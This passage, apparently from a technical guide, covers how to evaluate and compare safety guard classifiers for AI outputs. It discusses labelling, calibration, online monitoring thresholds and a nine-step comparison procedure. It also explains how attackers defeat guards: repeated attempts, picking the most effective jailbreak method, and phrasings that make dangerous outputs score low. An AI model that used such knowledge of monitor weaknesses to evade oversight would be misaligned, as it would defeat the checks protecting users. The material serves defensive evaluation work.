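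The same check makes a reclassification table useful. When outputs move in both directions, the company has to label a sample from each direction. It should also have several people check every output that anyone labels dangerous, because mislabelling even 1% of the harmless outputs on which the classifiers disagree as dangerous would double the apparent event rate.

Labelling only the outputs on which two classifiers disagree is enough to choose between them, but calibrating either one requires labelled outputs from the whole range of scores. Developers can find more dangerous outputs with the same number of labels by sampling more heavily at high scores, then weighting each output by how much traffic it represents to correct for the uneven sampling.

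### Attackers

People who want dangerous outputs try to get past a guard and can keep trying, whereas patients do not adjust their blood pressure to manipulate a risk model's prediction. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of getting past the new guard, someone who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 89% for the old guard. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than this.

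An average over many kinds of attack is a poor guide to the success rate of the kind that attackers will choose. Huang and colleagues set each guard's cut-off on ordinary data, then ran six jailbreak methods against a language model, giving the guard only the first ten tokens of each reply. With Qwen3Guard in place, the success rate on one set of harmful requests was 1% for two of the methods and 15% for another. If a company reported the average of 6.5%, it would be giving the success rate for an attacker who picks methods at random.

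Successful attacks undermine calibration because they change the scores that dangerous outputs get, while the base-rate correction only allows for a change in how many outputs are dangerous. A score of 0.2 may have meant almost no risk when the developer calibrated the guard, but may mean substantial risk once attackers have found a phrasing that gives dangerous outputs that score. Even when the attack stays the same, calibration can vary between AI systems because they reply in different styles. When Liu and colleagues sorted attacked responses by the model that wrote them, WildGuard's expected calibration error ranged from 9% to 37%.

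### Thresholds that control an error rate

Some monitors avoid probabilities altogether. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, read a guard's score while an AI system is still producing its output and raise an alarm as soon as the score crosses a cut-off. They choose the cut-off by *risk control*, which limits how often false alarms occur. With *n* harmless examples, of which a given cut-off would flag *k*, the simpler version of the rule picks the most sensitive cut-off for which

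(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. With 2,000 harmless examples and a limit of 0.5%, the cut-off may flag nine of them. The additional 1 in the numerator is the price of a small sample. With fewer than 199 examples, no cut-off satisfies a limit of 0.5%, even if it flags none of them.

The method uses only the order of the scores, so exaggerated scores do not affect it. It can also limit the share of dangerous outputs that are missed, but a 1% limit requires at least 99 dangerous examples, and finding them in random traffic would mean labelling about 99,000 outputs. These limits hold on average over possible sets of examples. A stricter version holds with a chosen confidence but needs more data. At 95% confidence, a 5% limit requires at least 59 examples instead of 19.

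A monitor can meet a limit on false alarms and still miss many unsafe outputs. Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors based on Llama Guard on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and found that they always caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe ones. On another dataset, a detector trained for the particular task caught close to 100%.

The limit also doesn't account for the base rate or the costs. In one experiment, the strictest limit was 5%, which in the example would allow about 50,000 false alarms per million outputs. A company can translate its threshold into a limit, but it then needs to estimate how many outputs are dangerous, just as it does for net benefit. The guarantee also requires future outputs to come from the same distribution as the examples, and attackers have an incentive to produce outputs that don't.

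### A procedure for comparing two guards

An evaluator who wants to report whether a new guard is better than the old one could proceed in this order:

1. Define in writing what counts as dangerous, and choose the threshold, or a range of thresholds, from the harm of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. Do this before running either guard.
2. Run both guards on the same outputs. Use a random sample of recent traffic and a separate set of new attacks, and never merge the two into one average.
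3. Have people label the outputs without seeing either guard's verdict. Label more of the disagreements and the high scores, weight the results back to the real traffic, and check every apparent event again.
4. Report how many events and how many non-events each guard flags, and how many of each moved in either direction. Give the true-positive and false-positive rates separately instead of adding them into an NRI.
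5. Calculate the difference in net benefit per million outputs at the real base rate, with a confidence interval, and compare each guard with flagging everything and flagging nothing. For guards that return only labels, the comparison on this sample ends here.
6. If both guards return scores, compare their true-positive rates at the same low false-positive rate. This separates better detection from a more sensitive cut-off.
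7. Recalibrate both guards in the same way, on outputs that are not part of the test. Then compare their Brier and log scores with those of a constant base-rate forecast. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that recalibrating predictions of whether a program would work improved their Brier scores substantially, yet left them little better than always predicting the average success rate.
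8. Plot calibration on the log-odds scale around the threshold, separately for important languages and types of request, and state how many events each plot contains.
9. Choose the final cut-off from the recalibrated probabilities, and confirm the net benefit on outputs that played no part in any earlier step. Repeat the comparison when the guard, the AI system behind it or the attacks change.
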